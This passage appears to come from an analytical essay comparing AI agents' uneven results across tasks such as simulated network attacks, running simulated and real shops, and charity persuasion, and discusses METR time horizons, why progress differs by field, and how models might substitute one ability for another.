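Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, have attempted three of the four tasks, which makes them useful for comparing performance across tasks.

| Task | Model | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a simulated company network | Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average; finished 0 of 10 attempts | An expert would need about 20 hours to finish |
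| Running a simulated vending machine for a year | Opus 4.6 | About $8,000, the highest score in early 2026 | About $63,000, the estimate for a strong human strategy |
| Running a simulated start-up for a year | Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million on average, first of 12 models | $200,000 at the start |
| Running a real shop with staff | Sonnet 4.6 | Lost $13,000 by late April; scheduled nobody for opening day | No human manager has run the same shop |
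| Asking people to give to charity | Opus 4.6 | Raised the average gift by 21.3 percentage points of a £1 bonus | Professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 points |

Opus 4.6 beat professionals at fundraising but stalled about halfway through the network attack. Anyone who had seen only the fundraising result would have overestimated its hacking ability. Opus 4.6's success in the start-up simulation would also have predicted Sonnet 4.6's performance in the real shop poorly, although Sonnet is the smaller model and may simply be less able.

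The comparison shows that one generation of models can far outperform human professionals at one task and fall well short of finishing another. It can't show whether models that are better than others at hacking are also better at persuasion, which would require results for many models. GPT-6 Astra's results hint that strengths go together to some extent, since it was among the best models at hacking, running the simulated vending machine and avoiding mistakes in military analysis.

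The scaffolds also differed. Opus 4.6 had a simple one for the network attack, while the shop's agent had cameras, a phone and a memory that kept losing information. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) describes a way to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's for coding agents. If the same model appears with several scaffolds, and the same scaffold with several models, a statistical model can estimate how much each contributes. The Claude results don't overlap in this way, so some of the differences in the table may come from the scaffolds.

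The table omits military planning because Kenneth Payne's crisis games used the older Claude Sonnet 4, and the US Air Force hasn't named the systems in its planning trials.

### METR's time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The testing organisation METR measures that length by how many minutes or hours the task takes a skilled person, which seems to avoid the problem with rankings.

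Scores on other tests predict these horizons well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks and gave each model a single capability number, C. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between C and the benchmark's difficulty. The formula that best matched METR's results was:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

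GPT-5 has a C of 2.65, which gives a horizon of about three hours. The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. It fits this well partly because METR's results cover a wide range of models, from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Epoch AI notes that models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Ho and colleagues also say that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do.

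Even a perfect prediction of METR's horizons would mainly be about software. METR's tasks mostly have clear goals and results that a computer can check, so a horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that a model can do 16 hours of a shop manager's work.

Human working time may also be the wrong measure of difficulty, because AI can do well at one task and badly at another that takes a person about as long. In the persuasion experiments, conversations took a median of 14 minutes and AI beat the experts. Writing a schedule for three employees might also take a manager about 14 minutes, but Luna, the agent in charge of the San Francisco shop, got it so wrong that the shop closed for three days.

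Some jobs also have no clear length. A shopkeeper with a three-year lease does thousands of short tasks, and mistakes in many of them do little harm. The job is hard because the tasks are connected. For example, the shopkeeper has to remember in March what a supplier promised in January. In war, a plan that takes a day to write may work against one enemy and fail against another.

### Reasons for uneven progress

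If success depends more on knowing the particulars of each field than on grasping general principles, models should improve fastest at the tasks developers can most easily train them on. This gives hacking a large advantage, because software can score a model's practice attacks. Programmers have also published huge amounts of code, along with explanations of what went wrong with it. There is no comparable public record of how shopkeepers handled late staff, or of what commanders privately doubted before a battle.

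Developers could train models on simulated businesses, and the models might improve quickly at running them even though feedback on business decisions is slow. Pan and colleagues note that individual decisions are hard to judge because their effects are delayed and mixed together, but that the final profit is easy to measure. A simulated year can also pass in much less than a year. The models would be learning the habits of simulated customers, though, so developers would still need to test whether the skill carries over to a real shop.

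Opponents are harder to simulate, because a model that practises against copies of itself may learn to beat only opponents that think as it does. Real defenders and enemies also change their methods once they have seen an attack, so older training data may be misleading. This is less of a problem in board games, where the rules stay fixed.

When a goal is vague, someone has to decide what counts as success before a computer can score it. More training would make a model better at raising the chosen score, such as a shop's bank balance, but would not show whether that was the right score to use.

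Persuasion doesn't fit this explanation neatly. It lacks an automatic check, yet models have done better against human experts at persuasion than at most other tasks. They already write quickly and know many facts from pretraining, which may be enough to persuade a stranger in a short conversation. Fast feedback seems to help models improve at a task, but they can also become good at a task without such feedback if it requires skills and knowledge they already have.

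### Using one ability in place of another

Uneven abilities would matter less if a system could use its strengths to make up for its weaknesses. A model that is bad at managing staff could hire a manager, write a program to plan the work, or earn money and buy whatever it lacks.

Suppose a business has a good month only if buying, pricing, sales and staffing all go well. A model handles each of the first three well 90% of the time, but staffing only 30% of the time. If the four outcomes are independent, the business has a good month about 22% of the time (0.9³ × 0.3). Making the model perfect at the first three would raise this only to 30%. Hiring someone who gets staffing right 90% of the time would raise it to about 66%. In jobs like this, fixing a model's worst weakness raises the chance of success far more than improving its strengths.

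Agents already make some of these exchanges. Luna found and paid painters, and Mona, the agent in charge of the Stockholm café, hired baristas. Cicero, Meta's system for playing Diplomacy, used a planning engine to choose its moves, and a model that programs well might write such an engine or find one online. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can score poorly on Epoch's general index and still be very capable in its own field, so a weak planner that can call on a specialised one may plan well. An attacker that can't break through a firewall may instead persuade an employee to reveal a password.

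*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives the clearest example of programming skill substituting for business experience. Agents ran a simulated start-up for 500 days, and the strongest wrote programs to forecast how many customers they would lose and how much cash they would have under different conditions. Even so, the models struggled to combine long-term planning, adapting to change and gathering information that could be unreliable.

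Earning money would be the most flexible substitute because money buys many other things, but the sums so far are small. GPT-6 Astra's final balance after a simulated year would pay a shop assistant at $22 an hour for about 700 hours, less than five months of full-time work. That would help a small shop but wouldn't buy much expert advice. A criminal with a capable hacking agent might raise far more and would face fewer limits on how to spend it.

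Other weaknesses are hard to fix with money. Money doesn't give a model legal authority over an air force, and hired people can refuse, cheat or report what they were asked to do. They also need supervision. Luna hired staff but let them arrive late week after week. Hiring another copy of the same model helps even less. Anthropic found that its AI chief executive shared many of the shop agent's blind spots.

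Substitution seems most promising when a model needs a well-defined piece of work that it can check, such as a sales forecast or a painted wall. It seems much less promising when the model doesn't detect that anything is missing, because then it won't look for help. For example, the agent that sold metal cubes at a loss in Anthropic's office could have recorded what it paid for them, but people had to give it a tool that showed the cost.
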